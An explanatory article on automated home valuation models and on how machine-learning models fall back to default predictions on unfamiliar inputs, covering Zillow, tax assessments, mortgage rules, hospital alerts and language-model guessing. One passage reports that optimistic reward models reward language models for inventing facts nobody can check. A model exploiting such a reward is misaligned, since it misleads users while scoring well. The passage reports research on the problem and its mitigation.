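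Listing sites such as Zillow and Redfin publish AVM estimates. Tax assessors use similar models to set homes' taxable values, and some firms use them to make cash offers for homes. Lenders use them to check that a home is worth enough to secure a loan. According to Brookings, a US research institute, AVMs sometimes replace human appraisers in lending, and federal agencies have allowed lenders to rely on them for more mortgages.

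### From sales records to an estimate

Developers start by collecting records. Zillow produces its estimate, the Zestimate, with a neural network that uses county and tax-assessor files, feeds from estate agents' shared listing databases, and facts that owners add.

Developers then remove sales whose prices do not reflect market value. Zillow leaves out foreclosure resales, for example, because those homes generally sell at a substantial discount. Some datasets also lack expensive homes. *On the Performance of LLMs for Real Estate Appraisal* (Geerts, Reusens and colleagues, 2025) uses about 288,000 sales in Flanders, Belgium, from 2015 to 2023. The highest price is €970,512, which suggests that someone removed sales above a cut-off price.

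Most models need a usable value in every field, so developers fill in the blanks, often with the average or the most common value. Some files also group large values, as in "five or more bathrooms".

The simplest automated valuation model (AVM) is a hedonic regression, a linear model that gives each recorded feature its own price. Others use boosted trees or neural networks. All of them must also adjust for changes in the market since each past sale.

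Some developers withhold estimates that they consider unreliable. Zillow has data on more than 124 million US homes and publishes Zestimates for 116 million.

### An architect-designed home

Suppose an architect designed a 2,400-square-foot house on three wooded acres outside the town in the earlier examples, and buyers would pay $900,000 for it. The county's file lists any lot larger than one acre as one acre. The field for the house's construction quality is blank, so the software fills in the average grade.

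| Part of the value | Worth ($ thousands) | What the model receives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An ordinary house of this size on one acre | 440 | correct floor area, age and number of rooms |
| Two more acres | 80 | "one acre or more" |
| High-quality construction | 160 | the average grade |
| The design and the setting | 220 | nothing, because no field records them |

The AVM returns $440,000. This is the right price for the home as recorded, and the model has not reverted. A check for unfamiliar inputs would not flag it, since the town has many houses of this size with average construction.

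If the owner corrects the lot size and the grade, a model that has learned the right price for each feature will return $680,000. But the correction also makes the input less familiar, because the training data may contain no home with both three acres and the top grade. A neural network might then revert toward a fallback value. If that value were $350,000 and the network moved halfway toward it, it would return $515,000. A tree-based model would treat the lot like the largest ones in its training data.

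A human appraiser might find that another house by the same architect sold nearby for $870,000 and rely heavily on that sale. The same sale would barely change the weights of an AVM trained on thousands of ordinary sales. When a neighbourhood has few sales, Zillow uses data from a larger area, up to the size of a county, and from neighbourhoods that its models identify as similar. The extra data helps with general price trends, but much less with a feature that hardly any home in the county has.

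The records can also be incomplete or out of date. *How Accurate Is a Zestimate* (Firks, 2026), an estate agent's guide for sellers in Naperville, Illinois, describes homes whose estimates were too low because the owners had improved them for a decade, and others whose estimates were too high because the file was 20 years out of date. Work done without a permit never appears in the assessor's file.

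### What Zillow's error figures measure

In July 2025, Zillow's median error was 1.83 percent for homes on the market and 7.01 percent for homes off the market. According to Firks, Zillow gave figures of 1.78 and 7.20 percent in August 2026.

Much of the difference between the two figures comes from the asking price, which the model receives once an owner lists a home. Zillow calculates the on-market error by comparing the final sale price with the last Zestimate before the seller accepts an offer. Suppose the owner of the architect-designed house asks $940,000 and a buyer pays $900,000. A model that weighted the asking price at 90 percent and its own estimate of $440,000 at 10 percent would return $890,000. Its error would fall from 51 percent to 1 percent, although it would still have no information about the design.

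The improvement can disappear if the home doesn't sell. Zillow returns a home to its off-market valuation after a year on the market, and notes that this can leave a large gap between the asking price and the Zestimate.

Zillow's regional figures show how much the asking price can make up for poor records.

| Area, July 2025 | Median error, on market | Median error, off market | Off-market estimates wrong by more than 20% |
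| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 1.83% | 7.01% | 16.8% |
| Las Vegas | 1.23% | 4.27% | 7.3% |
| Mississippi | 1.77% | 6.94% | 20.0% |
| Pittsburgh | 2.39% | 11.37% | 30.2% |
| Vermont | 2.43% | 12.03% | 32.2% |

Vermont's error is 5 percentage points above the national figure for off-market homes, but only 0.6 points above it for on-market homes. Mississippi's median error is slightly lower than the national median, but a larger share of its homes have errors above 20 percent. A place can therefore have a low median error even when the model does badly on a substantial minority of its homes.

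These tables group homes by region, so they don't show the error for architect-designed or expensive homes. They also leave out homes that never sold or have no published Zillow estimate, and they don't separate overestimates from underestimates. *The Zestimate Explained*, an older Zillow guide, says accuracy is lower where homes are unique or recent sales are few, but gives no figures for such homes.

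### Rural homes and human appraisals

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that buy US mortgages from lenders, hold appraisal records for 420,370 rural home purchases from late 2012 to early 2016, with an average price of about $220,000. A hedonic regression trained on 80 percent of these sales explained 68 percent of the variance in log price in the remaining 20 percent. Its root mean squared error was 0.32 on the log scale, which corresponds to an estimate about 38 percent too high or 27 percent too low.

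A random forest did somewhat better, explaining 72 percent of the variance, while boosted trees did about as well as the regression. Adding urban sales to the training data improved the forest but none of the other models. The forest's advantage came largely from detail in the appraisers' reports. When the models had only basic facts such as the number of bedrooms, the age of the house and the state, the forest was barely better than the rest.

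Human appraisals of rural homes also contain errors. About 25 percent of the rural appraisals were more than 5 percent above the agreed price, compared with 12.7 percent of urban ones. More than 90 percent of US purchase appraisals match or exceed the agreed price, partly because a low appraisal can stop a sale. An appraisal that matches the sale price is therefore no more independent of that price than a Zestimate that uses the asking price.

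Martin (2026), in *Digital valuations rival full inspections on accuracy*, reports on an analysis of 1.17 million Australian lending records by Cotality, a company that sells property valuations. Automated valuation models (AVMs) came within 10 percent of the benchmark about as often as full inspections did. This is good evidence about the average loan but weaker evidence about unusual homes, because lenders may send those to inspectors and use AVMs for the easier ones.

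The Appraisal Institute, a US appraisers' association, argues that automated valuation models have particular difficulty with unusual, rural, newly built and highly customised homes (*Modernizing Mortgage Valuation Practices Consistent with Safety, Soundness, and Consumer Protection*, 2026). Its letter to bank regulators gives plausible reasons, such as water rights, mixed uses and a lack of comparable sales, but it contains no measured errors, and appraisers have a financial interest in the outcome.

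This evidence is consistent with larger errors on unusual homes but does not establish reversion. The rural test could not have established it because it split sales at random, which made its test homes no less familiar than its training homes.

### Why tax assessments favour expensive homes

Property tax in most US jurisdictions is meant to be proportional to a home's value. If an assessor used the AVM's estimate for the architect-designed house, the owner would pay tax on $440,000 instead of $900,000. The owner of a $150,000 house with an unrecorded damp basement might pay tax on $200,000.

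Christopher Berry's *Reassessing the Property Tax* (2021) compared assessments with sale prices for millions of US homes. Assessments tended to be a larger share of the sale price for cheap homes than for expensive homes in the same jurisdiction. On average, the effective tax rate on homes in the cheapest tenth was more than twice the rate on homes in the most expensive tenth.

Regression to the mean could produce a difference of this size without any favouritism. For the rural sales, the regression's error and R² imply that log price has a standard deviation of about 0.56. If log prices follow a bell curve, the most expensive tenth of homes sold for about seven times as much as the cheapest tenth. On the log scale, the regression's estimates for these two groups would be 32 percent closer together than their prices. An assessor who used those estimates would give the cheapest tenth a ratio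 of assessment to price about 1.9 times that of the most expensive tenth.

Noisy sale prices could make even a perfect assessor look unfair. A home worth $300,000 might sell for $270,000 because the owner is in a hurry. The correct assessment is 11 percent above the sale price, and the analyst puts the home in a cheaper group than it belongs in. But if bargaining moves prices by about 10 percent, and prices are as spread out as in the rural file, a perfect assessor would appear to overassess the cheapest tenth by only about 6 percent relative to the most expensive tenth.

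Appeals can widen the gap. If half the owners in the most expensive tenth win a 10 percent reduction and nobody in the cheapest tenth does, the ratio rises from about 1.9 to 2.0. Appeals happen after the assessor has set the values, so they cannot explain inequality in the original assessments. Infrequent reassessment can explain it if prices have risen fastest in expensive areas since the last valuation.

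Some of the missing information is available to assessors. *The Assessment Gap* (2022), by Carlos Avenancio-León and Troup Howard, used data on 118 million US homes and found that Black and Hispanic residents faced a tax burden 10 to 13 percent higher than others for the same public services. One cause was that assessments responded less than market prices did to neighbourhood characteristics. The rates at which owners filed and won appeals also differed by race. Assessors can correct the neighbourhood problem with more local price data, but they have to visit a home to find a damp basement.

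Reversion on unfamiliar inputs is not needed to explain these results, since cheap homes are common in most assessors' files.

### Zillow Offers

In 2018 Zillow started a business called Zillow Offers, which bought homes from their owners, made repairs and resold them. On 2 November 2021 the company announced that it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its staff.

Zillow reported buying 9,680 homes in the third quarter of 2021 and selling 3,032. It reduced the recorded value of its unsold homes by $304 million, or about $31,000 for each of the roughly 9,800 homes it owned, because it had paid more than it now expected to sell them for. Its home-buying segment lost $881 million that year, according to its annual report.

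The chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices". An AVM for a listing site only has to estimate what a home would sell for today, but Zillow Offers also had to predict its price three to six months later. Suppose the firm correctly values a home at $400,000 in July and expects prices to rise 6 percent before it resells. If they rise only 1 percent, which is an example of concept shift, the home sells for $404,000 instead of $424,000. Every other home the firm bought that month has a similar shortfall, so buying more homes doesn't reduce the risk.

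Errors on individual homes would partly cancel out if the firm bought every home it valued, but owners choose which offers to accept. Suppose three homes are each worth $400,000 and the firm offers $360,000, $400,000 and $440,000. An owner who knows roughly what the home is worth will refuse the first offer. The firm buys the other two and pays $20,000 too much on average, even though its three estimates were right on average.

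This effect depends on the size of the errors. If an AVM's errors follow a bell curve with a median size of 7 percent, and owners accept every offer above the true value, the firm overpays by an average of 8.3 percent. Lowering all its offers by 5 percent reduces the average overpayment only to 6.7 percent, because the offers owners still accept are those with the largest errors. Inspections before the final offer reduce the problem, and some owners accept less than the full value for a quick sale.

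Unusual homes make this selection worse. If the model's valuations revert toward the town's average of $350,000, the owner of the architect-designed house would turn down an offer of $440,000, while the owner of an unusual house worth $250,000 would accept an offer close to the average. The firm would buy the unusual homes it had overvalued and none of those it had undervalued.

Home-buying firms try to avoid unusual homes. *Why Is Intermediating Houses So Difficult?* (Buchak et al., 2020) found that these firms concentrate on markets where homes sell easily and automated valuation models (AVMs) have small errors. The firms' prices closely matched those from a simple hedonic model. The paper concludes that fast offers leave out information that is hard to put into an AVM, which exposes the firms to owners who know more.

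The timing of Zillow's losses suggests that its forecast was the main cause. Owners could pick the generous offers in every quarter, yet Zillow did better than it expected on resales in the second quarter, when prices were rising quickly. Press reports later said that Zillow had raised its offers during 2021 to buy more homes, so management decisions also contributed. The company's published results do not separate losses on unusual homes from those on ordinary ones, and contain no evidence of reversion.

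### Language models as appraisers

Whiddon (2026) reports in *AI is Changing Home Value Estimates Beyond Zestimate* that by July 2026, consumers were asking AI systems for home values and pricing advice. A language model can estimate a home's value without training on local sales, though it does better when the user supplies some examples.

Geerts and colleagues tested three language models on 1,000 homes each from King County in the US, Flanders, Barcelona and Beijing. Of the twelve kinds of prompt they tried, the best overall included ten past examples, five near the home being valued and five similar to it in features such as size. They compared the results with a nearest-neighbour method and with boosted trees trained on the full local dataset.

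| Average absolute error | King County | Flanders | Barcelona | Beijing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini, ten examples | 18.6% | 31.7% | 18.4% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, ten examples | 19.1% | 34.4% | 18.3% | 40.2% |
| Nearest neighbours | 21.1% | 32.1% | 26.4% | 38.1% |
| Boosted trees | 13.8% | 26.3% | 15.6% | 10.6% |
| Boosted trees without map coordinates | 23.9% | 31.4% | 19.4% | 24.3% |

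The last two rows show that the boosted trees' error in Beijing more than doubled without coordinates. The language models received both coordinates and addresses, but GPT-4o-mini listed location among the five features that mattered most to its estimates in Barcelona but in no other city. Geerts and colleagues acknowledge that a model's account of its own reasoning is not always reliable.

In King County, a prompt with a market report and ten nearby sales reduced the best language model's error to 13.9 percent, almost the same as the boosted trees'. In Beijing, a market report lowered Llama 3.1 70B's error from 40.2 to 33.2 percent.

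GPT-4o-mini's percentage errors in Beijing had a standard deviation of only 11 points around their average, so most homes had errors of a similar size. This does not look like reversion toward an average price, which would have produced small errors for homes near that average and large errors for the others. The pattern fits Geerts and colleagues' explanation that the models failed to capture changes in Beijing's prices over time.

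The researchers also had each model produce a price range that should contain the true price 90 percent of the time. GPT-4o-mini's ranges contained it for 35.5 percent of homes in King County, 25.8 percent in Flanders, 40.3 percent in Barcelona and 1.2 percent in Beijing. Its ranges in King County averaged about $98,000 wide. The boosted trees, with a separate statistical method for setting the ranges, contained the true price for 90.5 percent of homes there, and their ranges averaged about $316,000 wide.

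The language models in this study date from 2024 and are much weaker than those available in late 2026, so current models may have smaller errors. The study also did not sort homes by how unfamiliar they were, so it does not show whether a language model would value the architect-designed house near the local average.

### The US quality-control rule

Six US agencies have adopted a rule on the AVMs that lenders use. It applies when a mortgage originator or an issuer of mortgage-backed securities uses an AVM to value a borrower's main home for a credit decision, or for certain decisions about selling loans to investors. The FDIC's *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models*, the rule as published by the federal deposit insurer, requires these firms to have policies and controls designed to meet five standards:

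- give good reason to trust the estimates
- guard against tampering with the data
- try to keep conflicts of interest out of the valuation
- test and review randomly chosen valuations
- obey the laws against discrimination.

The rule sets no maximum error and no testing method because the agencies wanted firms to adapt their controls to their own size and risks. A random sample will contain few unusual homes, and the five standards don't require separate results by type of home, so a lender could meet the testing standard with a model that is accurate on average but inaccurate on unusual homes.

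Some commenters on the proposal wanted the rule to apply to the companies that build AVMs, because lenders have no control over how the models work. The agencies kept lenders and issuers responsible, as the underlying law does, and said these firms could work with their suppliers. The rule also excludes AVMs that firms use only to monitor existing loans. Its definition does not cover Zestimates on a public website or valuations for property tax.

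The rule took effect on 1 October 2025, according to Mayer Brown's *Mortgage Originators and Secondary Market Participants Take Note* (2025). It creates no new penalties, so regulators enforce it through their existing powers. A House resolution to cancel the consumer finance regulator's version went to a committee in February 2025, according to Congress.wiki (2025), but did not stop the rule.

In March 2026, President Trump ordered bank regulators to modernise their appraisal rules. The order's aims include wider use of "alternative valuation models" and fewer appraisals for low-risk transactions, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order does not itself change any regulation, according to Cooley's *Executive Order Seeks to Expand Access to Mortgage Credit*.

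Since then, the dispute has mainly been about when a lender needs an appraisal. Federal rules currently exempt home loans of up to $400,000, so lenders can use a simpler evaluation for these loans, often with an AVM. In August 2026, three banking and housing-finance associations asked regulators to raise the limit to $625,000, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations give recommendations for improving home appraisal regulations* (2026). In their letter of 1 September, the appraisers oppose an increase, though they give the proposed limit as $650,000.

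The exemption depends on the size of the loan, so it can apply to an expensive, unusual home. If the owner of the architect-designed house asked to borrow $380,000, the lender could rely on the AVM's value of $440,000. The loan would appear to be 86 percent of the home's value instead of the actual 42 percent, so the owner might pay a higher interest rate.

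## When the fallback value is a safe decision and when it is not

A prediction affects people only through the decision based on it. A lender compares a valuation with the size of the loan, and a hospital compares a patient's predicted risk with its threshold for calling a doctor. When a model's prediction reverts to a fallback value, the lender or hospital applies the same rule to that value. Whether the resulting action is cautious depends on which actions the rule allows and how much harm each mistake would do.

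### A task with an option to abstain

Kang and colleagues tested this with photographs from the ten classes of CIFAR-10. A model could label each photograph or abstain. It earned 1 point for a correct label, lost 4 for a wrong one, and earned 0 for abstaining.

One network learned to predict the reward for each of these 11 options, and the researchers' rule picked the option with the highest prediction. Because the network trained with squared error, its fallback value for each option is that option's average reward. As calculated earlier, this average is −3.5 for every label, and it is 0 for abstaining. If the network's predictions revert completely to these values, the rule therefore abstains.

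Partial reversion can be enough to make the rule abstain. Suppose the network predicts a reward of 0.9 for labelling a clear photograph "car", and noise moves that prediction a quarter of the way to −3.5. The new prediction is 0.9 − 0.25 × 4.4 = −0.2, which is below 0. As the team added more noise to photographs of cars, the predicted rewards approached their averages and the rule abstained more often.

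An ordinary classifier trained with cross-entropy reverts to the class frequencies, here 10 percent for each class. If the decision rule always picks the most probable label, it never abstains, so reverting doesn't lead to a safe decision as it does for the network that predicts rewards. When the classifier gives "cat" a probability of 12 percent and each other class slightly less than 10 percent, the rule picks "cat", and the expected reward is 0.12 − 0.88 × 4 = −3.4.

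### The comparison on four datasets

Kang and colleagues compared the two approaches on CIFAR-10, the OfficeHome furniture images and the two BREEDS datasets. Both approaches received similar rewards on familiar images. As the images became less familiar, the reward network abstained more often and its advantage over the plain classifier grew.

The team also estimated the best achievable result with an "oracle," a classifier that abstained whenever its highest probability fell below the ideal threshold for these rewards. They first adjusted its probabilities to match its accuracy on the unfamiliar images, which a developer could not normally do in advance. The reward network's results were much closer to the oracle's than to the plain classifier's.

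The plain classifier had a serious handicap, because the researchers gave it no confidence threshold. If a label has probability p of being right, its expected reward is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−4) = 5p − 4

This is positive only when p exceeds 0.8, so abstaining is better whenever the top probability is below 80 percent. A classifier that has reverted to 10 percent per class would also abstain under this rule. Its probabilities may have contained all the information needed for a cautious decision, but always picking the top label ignored that information.

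A fairer comparison would have used the same classifier with a threshold of 0.8 and no adjustment on unfamiliar images. Without that test, the experiment supports giving a model an option to abstain and a penalty for mistakes, but it does not show that predicting rewards works better than using a threshold. The team did not aim to find the best method and says its own is probably not the best available.

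A threshold also depends on accurate probabilities. Suppose a classifier reports 95 percent confidence on unfamiliar photographs but labels only 60 percent of them correctly. It would label all of them, for an average reward of 5 × 0.6 − 4 = −1, compared with 0 for abstaining.

Even a network that predicts rewards does not always revert to abstaining. If one class makes up a share q of the training data, choosing it blindly earns 5q − 4 on average. Suppose a bank applies the same rewards to card payments, and 99 percent of past payments were legitimate. Blind approval then earns 0.95, so a model that reverts will approve every unfamiliar payment. Small penalties can have the same effect when classes are equally common. If the penalty for a wrong label in the ten-class task were only 0.1 points, labelling blindly would earn 0.1 − 0.09 = 0.01, slightly more than abstaining.

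### When the default is silence

Suppose 2 percent of a hospital's patients have a dangerous condition, and software alerts a doctor when the predicted risk reaches 10 percent. A classifier trained on these patients has a fallback value of 2 percent. If it reverts to that value on an unfamiliar patient, the software sends no alert, and the doctor sees the same thing as for a familiar patient in good health. Rates this low are common in hospital prediction. According to *Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model*, about 2 percent of patients admitted to US hospitals die during their stay.

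A model can miss a patient even when its prediction reverts only partway to the fallback value. With two classes, the difference between a classifier's raw scores is the logarithm of the odds, log(p / (1 − p)). This is −0.41 for a risk of 40 percent and −3.89 for the fallback value of 2 percent. Suppose a patient's symptoms would justify a prediction of 40 percent, but the score moves 60 percent of the way back to the fallback value because the patient is unfamiliar. The score is then −3.89 + 0.4 × 3.49 = −2.50, which is a risk of 7.6 percent. This is nearly four times the average risk but still too low to trigger an alert.

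Not alerting can still be the right decision for a patient about whom the hospital knows nothing. An alert threshold of 10 percent makes sense if missing a case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, because at that probability the expected harm is the same with or without an alert (0.9 × 1 = 0.1 × 9). For a patient drawn at random from the usual population, where 2 percent are cases, the expected harm is equivalent to 0.02 × 9 = 0.18 false alarms without an alert and 0.98 with one.

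This calculation no longer holds if unfamiliar patients have the condition more often than the training patients did. Suppose 150 of 1,000 unfamiliar patients have it. Staying silent for all 1,000 gives a total loss of 150 × 9 = 1,350, while alerting for all of them gives 850 × 1 = 850. The fallback value comes from the training patients, so it doesn't reflect the higher rate in the new group. Reverting to it also discards whatever the model could have learned from an individual patient's symptoms, even if the average risk is the same in both groups.

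Changing the mix of training cases does not solve the problem by itself. When a condition is rare, a developer may train on equal numbers of sick and healthy patients. This raises the fallback value to 50 percent, but it also multiplies the predicted odds for familiar patients by 49. To keep the same decisions for those patients, the developer has to raise the alert threshold from 10 percent to about 84 percent. The fallback value of 50 percent is still below the threshold, so the software issues no alert for the same unfamiliar patients as before.

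### Chest X-rays with unfamiliar diseases

*CheXseen* (2021) documents a similar clinical error. The researchers trained chest X-ray models to recognise three diseases and the absence of disease, then tested them on X-rays that showed six other diseases. The models tended to classify the other diseases as "no disease".

Reversion could explain the result, but so could other faults. One model had trained on X-rays that showed the six diseases but had no labels for them, so it may have learned to ignore their signs. Another had trained only on X-rays that showed none of the six. An X-ray with an unfamiliar disease might differ from those only in one small area. The model could correctly find no sign of the three diseases it had learned to detect and return "no disease", without any loss of signal.

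Missing the disease is not enough to show that a model reverted, but the predicted probabilities would help to separate these explanations. If 40 percent of the training X-rays showed no disease, a model that reverted would give "no disease" a probability of about 40 percent. A probability of 95 percent would be far above this fallback value and would suggest a different cause.

Unfamiliar images can also cause false alarms. *A knee cannot have lung disease* (Wollek et al., 2022) found that a chest X-ray model trained only on familiar images treated unfamiliar ones as if they were familiar, which increased false positives. The study tested one network design on public data. False positives do not rule out reversion. If a disease appears in 15 percent of the training X-rays and the alert threshold is 10 percent, a model that reverts to that 15 percent rate will raise an alert for every unfamiliar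 image.

### Who bears the cost of an average price

The same valuation can be cautious for one person and risky for another. Suppose a model values two unusual homes at the town's average of $350,000. One is worth $250,000 and the other $600,000.

A lender who offers 80 percent of the valuation would lend $280,000 on the cheaper home. If the borrower stopped paying, a sale would not recover the whole loan. On the more expensive home, the lender would be well protected, but an owner who sold at the model's price would lose $250,000. An owner who wanted to borrow against the home might also get a smaller loan than it could support.

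A lender could replace squared error with a loss that penalizes each dollar of overvaluation four times as much as each dollar of undervaluation. The best constant is then the price with one fifth of past sales below it. For the ten sales used earlier, this is any price from $240,000 to $260,000. A seller with the opposite priorities could reverse the weights, and the best constant would be any price from $380,000 to $450,000. If we take the midpoint of each range, the same sales produce a fallback value of $250,000 for the lender and $415,000 for the seller.

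The lender's loss also lowers valuations for familiar homes. Suppose the prices of homes with the same recorded facts follow a bell curve with an average of $300,000 and a standard deviation of $20,000. The model would value these homes at about $283,000, because one fifth of them sell for less than that. This discount is small compared with the gap between $350,000 and $250,000, but it applies to every borrower with such a home.

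The lower fallback value reduces the lender's risk but doesn't remove it. A fallback of $250,000 would still overvalue an unusual home worth $180,000, and it would leave the owner of the $600,000 home worse off than before.

### Default answers in language models

A person who asks a language model for advice can also get either a guess or an "I don't know." According to Kang and colleagues, which one the model gives by default depends on the unfamiliar questions in its fine-tuning data. Other researchers had already found that training models to decline difficult questions made their answers more factual, and Kang and colleagues offered a general explanation for why this works.

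In the trivia experiment described earlier, researchers set the default by labelling unfamiliar questions "I don't know". The same researchers also set it through reinforcement learning, in which a model becomes more likely to give the kinds of answer that earned it high rewards. They used multiple-choice questions with four answers and a fifth option for abstaining.

| Reward scheme | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Abstaining | Average reward for a random guess | Best blind choice |
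| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abstaining costs as much as an error | +2 | −3 | −3 | −1.75 | guess |
| Abstaining is free | +2 | −3 | 0 | −1.75 | abstain |

A random guess is right one time in four, so it earns an average of 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × (−3) = −1.75 points, which is better than losing 3 points for abstaining but worse than abstaining without penalty. On familiar questions, the models trained under both schemes favoured the correct answer. As the questions became less familiar, the models that lost 3 points for abstaining increasingly guessed at random, while the models that could abstain without penalty increasingly abstained. The same pattern appeared with trivia questions.

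The experiment used the same base model and questions for both reward schemes, so it isolates the effect of the reward better than a comparison between commercial models could. A developer who treats "I don't know" as a failed answer should expect the model to guess when it doesn't know.

Checking every claim in a long answer, such as a biography, takes a lot of work, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to score the answers. This model can add errors of its own, because Kang and colleagues found that reward models have defaults too. They trained several to predict 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a false one. On unfamiliar test cases, the predictions moved toward 1 when all the unfamiliar training examples were correct answers, and toward 0 when they were all false.

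A reward model whose scores for unfamiliar claims move toward 1 will reward a language model for inventing facts that neither model can check, while scores that move toward 0 will discourage some true statements as well as false ones. The team found that overestimated rewards tended to do more harm, so they built "conservative" reward models that avoid high scores for unfamiliar claims. Language models trained with these gave factual answers more reliably than those trained with standard reward models when writing biographies and describing the plots of books and films. However, they may leave out unusual but true details.

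All of the controlled tests with short answers used Llama 2 7B, which is far weaker than the language models of late 2026. The tests show that training can set that model's default, but companies now combine many kinds of training, several of which could affect how often a model guesses.

### How often current models guess

Jackson, Keating and colleagues at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduced a test of factual knowledge that also measures guessing in *AA-Omniscience* (2025). The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The current version has 3,000, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

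The "hallucination rate" on this test is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

Artificial Analysis measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a correct one. In November 2026, this rate at maximum effort was 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports rates of 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort, and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon.

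Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* also gives each model a net score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. This is an abstention task in which a wrong answer loses 1 point, so answering raises a model's expected score when it is more than 50 percent likely to be right. The published figures are enough to estimate how the models would score if a wrong answer lost 4 points, as in the photograph task.

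| Model | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Score if an error costs 1 | Score if an error costs 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum effort | 79% | about 12% | 67 | about 31 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 58% | about 5% | 54 | about 40 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | about 65% | about 17% | 48 | about −4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | about 2% | 46 | about 40 |

The best model depends on the penalty for an error. Claude Fable 5.2 leads when the penalty is 1 point, but both Gemini models overtake it when the penalty is 4 points. Claude Opus 5.5 answers more questions correctly than either Gemini model, but with the 4-point penalty it scores slightly worse than a model that declined every question. The last column assumes that the models would answer the same way under the new scoring, but some might decline more often if a user told them about the higher penalty.

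The hallucination rate is easy to misread because it covers only the questions a model failed to answer correctly, and these differ between models. Claude Fable 5.2 fails on 21 percent of the questions and Gemini 4 Argon on 52 percent. Fable's failed questions are probably harder, so the two rates do not compare behaviour on the same questions. A low rate also does not require much knowledge. The small model LFM3-1.7B has one of the lowest rates, at 8 percent, and a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

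Models differ widely in these figures, but the figures don't establish that fine-tuning is the reason, because the models tested are finished products that also differ in their earlier training, their instructions and how long they reason. The effort setting alone may matter a good deal, since Artificial Analysis lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 4 percent with medium effort and 11 percent with high effort.

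A model's guessing can change much more than its knowledge. On an earlier version of the test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a guessing rate of 51 percent, down from 92 percent, while its accuracy rose only modestly, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September. Artificial Analysis later removed questions that had become too easy, so these rates are not directly comparable with the newer ones. The drop is consistent with developers being able to train a model to decline more often, but it does not show what OpenAI changed.

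### Choosing a loss so that the default action is safe

Kang and colleagues propose choosing the loss so that the fallback value leads to a cautious action. The developer first lists the possible actions, including referral to a person, and assigns a penalty to each mistake and each referral. The developer then works out which single action would do best on the training data if it were chosen for every input. A model that predicts the penalty for each action will choose that action when it reverts to the fallback value.

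The hospital example shows what the rule can cost. Suppose the hospital adds an option to refer a patient for a brief check, which costs half as much as a false alarm and always finds the condition. Missing a case still costs 9. The average costs across all patients are then

- silence: 0.02 × 9 = 0.18
- referral: 0.5
- alert: 0.98 × 1 = 0.98

Because the condition is rare, staying silent still has the lowest average loss when the model has no information about the patient. A model that reverts to its fallback value will therefore not refer unfamiliar patients. Adding an option to abstain was enough in the photograph task because labelling without information had such a high average loss.

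To make referral the default, the developer would have to set the penalty for a missed case above 25, because 0.02 × 25 = 0.5. This would also change decisions about familiar patients, because raising the penalty from 9 to 25 lowers the risk above which referral is better than silence from 5.6 percent to 2 percent. The hospital would have to check every familiar patient with a risk between those two values, although these checks are not worthwhile under the penalties it estimated itself. If such patients made up a tenth of 50,000 admissions, the hospital would do 5,000 extra checks a year.

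A developer can partly avoid this problem by training on unfamiliar cases labeled with the cautious answer, as in the "I don't know" experiment. Wollek et al. also trained with unfamiliar images, which substantially improved their model's performance on ordinary chest X-rays, even when the added images were of kinds that would not occur in use. However, somebody has to collect such cases, and the model may not give the cautious answer for other kinds of unfamiliar cases.

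The design rule fails completely if the model does not revert. Suppose a lender's model predicts the profit on a home loan, and referral to a human underwriter has a profit of zero. For homes between 1,000 and 3,000 square feet, the model has learned

profit in thousands of dollars = −4.5 + 0.002 × floor area

If the average home has 2,000 square feet, the average profit is −$500, so a model that reverted to the average would refer an unfamiliar application. But a ReLU network with few inputs may continue the linear trend. For a house of 8,000 square feet, it would predict a profit of $11,500, higher than for any home in its training data, and approve the loan. A tree-based model would predict about $1,500, the value at the edge of the data, and also approve it. Neither model would return the safe fallback value the lender chose. Image networks can fail in this way too, as the noisy face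 photographs and the adversarial digits showed.

A separate rule can provide the cautious action whether or not the network reverts to its fallback value. With the mixing method of Ziomek and colleagues, described earlier, the hospital could choose a fallback risk of 15 percent for unfamiliar patients and leave predictions for familiar patients almost unchanged. If the network predicted a risk of 2 percent for a very unfamiliar patient and the method gave that prediction a weight of 0.3, the combined risk would be 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 15 = 11.1 percent, enough for an alert. If the method wrongly classified the same patient as familiar and gave the prediction a weight of 0.9, the combined risk would be 3.3 percent, and the software would not issue an alert.

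## Checks on a single input before its prediction is used

To apply a cautious rule to unfamiliar homes, a lender has to recognise them before their sale prices are known. The available checks compute a score from the home's recorded facts, the model's internal numbers or its prediction, and flag the home if the score crosses a threshold. They all depend on what the records contain, so they would probably all miss the architect-designed house.

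### Range and combination rules

The simplest check flags any value outside the training range, as described earlier. A reviewer can see at once which value caused the flag.

Narrowing the ranges can produce many false alarms when there are many variables. Suppose a developer flags any home with a value outside the middle 98 percent of the training data for that variable. This flags 2 percent of ordinary homes with one variable, but 1 − 0.98⁸⁰, or about 80 percent, with 80 independent variables. Real housing variables are correlated, so the figure would be lower, but the developer would still need wider limits or fewer variables.

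A combination rule can catch homes that range rules miss, such as the 900-square-foot home with four bathrooms. It might flag a home if fewer than ten past sales had a similar floor area and the same number of bathrooms. But 80 variables form 3,160 pairs, and most pairs have no obvious rule.

### Distance to the training data

Distance checks cover many variables at once. The k-nearest-neighbour distance is the average distance from a home to the k most similar homes in the training data, after the developer has rescaled the variables so that square feet don't swamp bathrooms. The Mahalanobis distance instead measures how far a home is from the average home, allowing for how the variables move together:

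d = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

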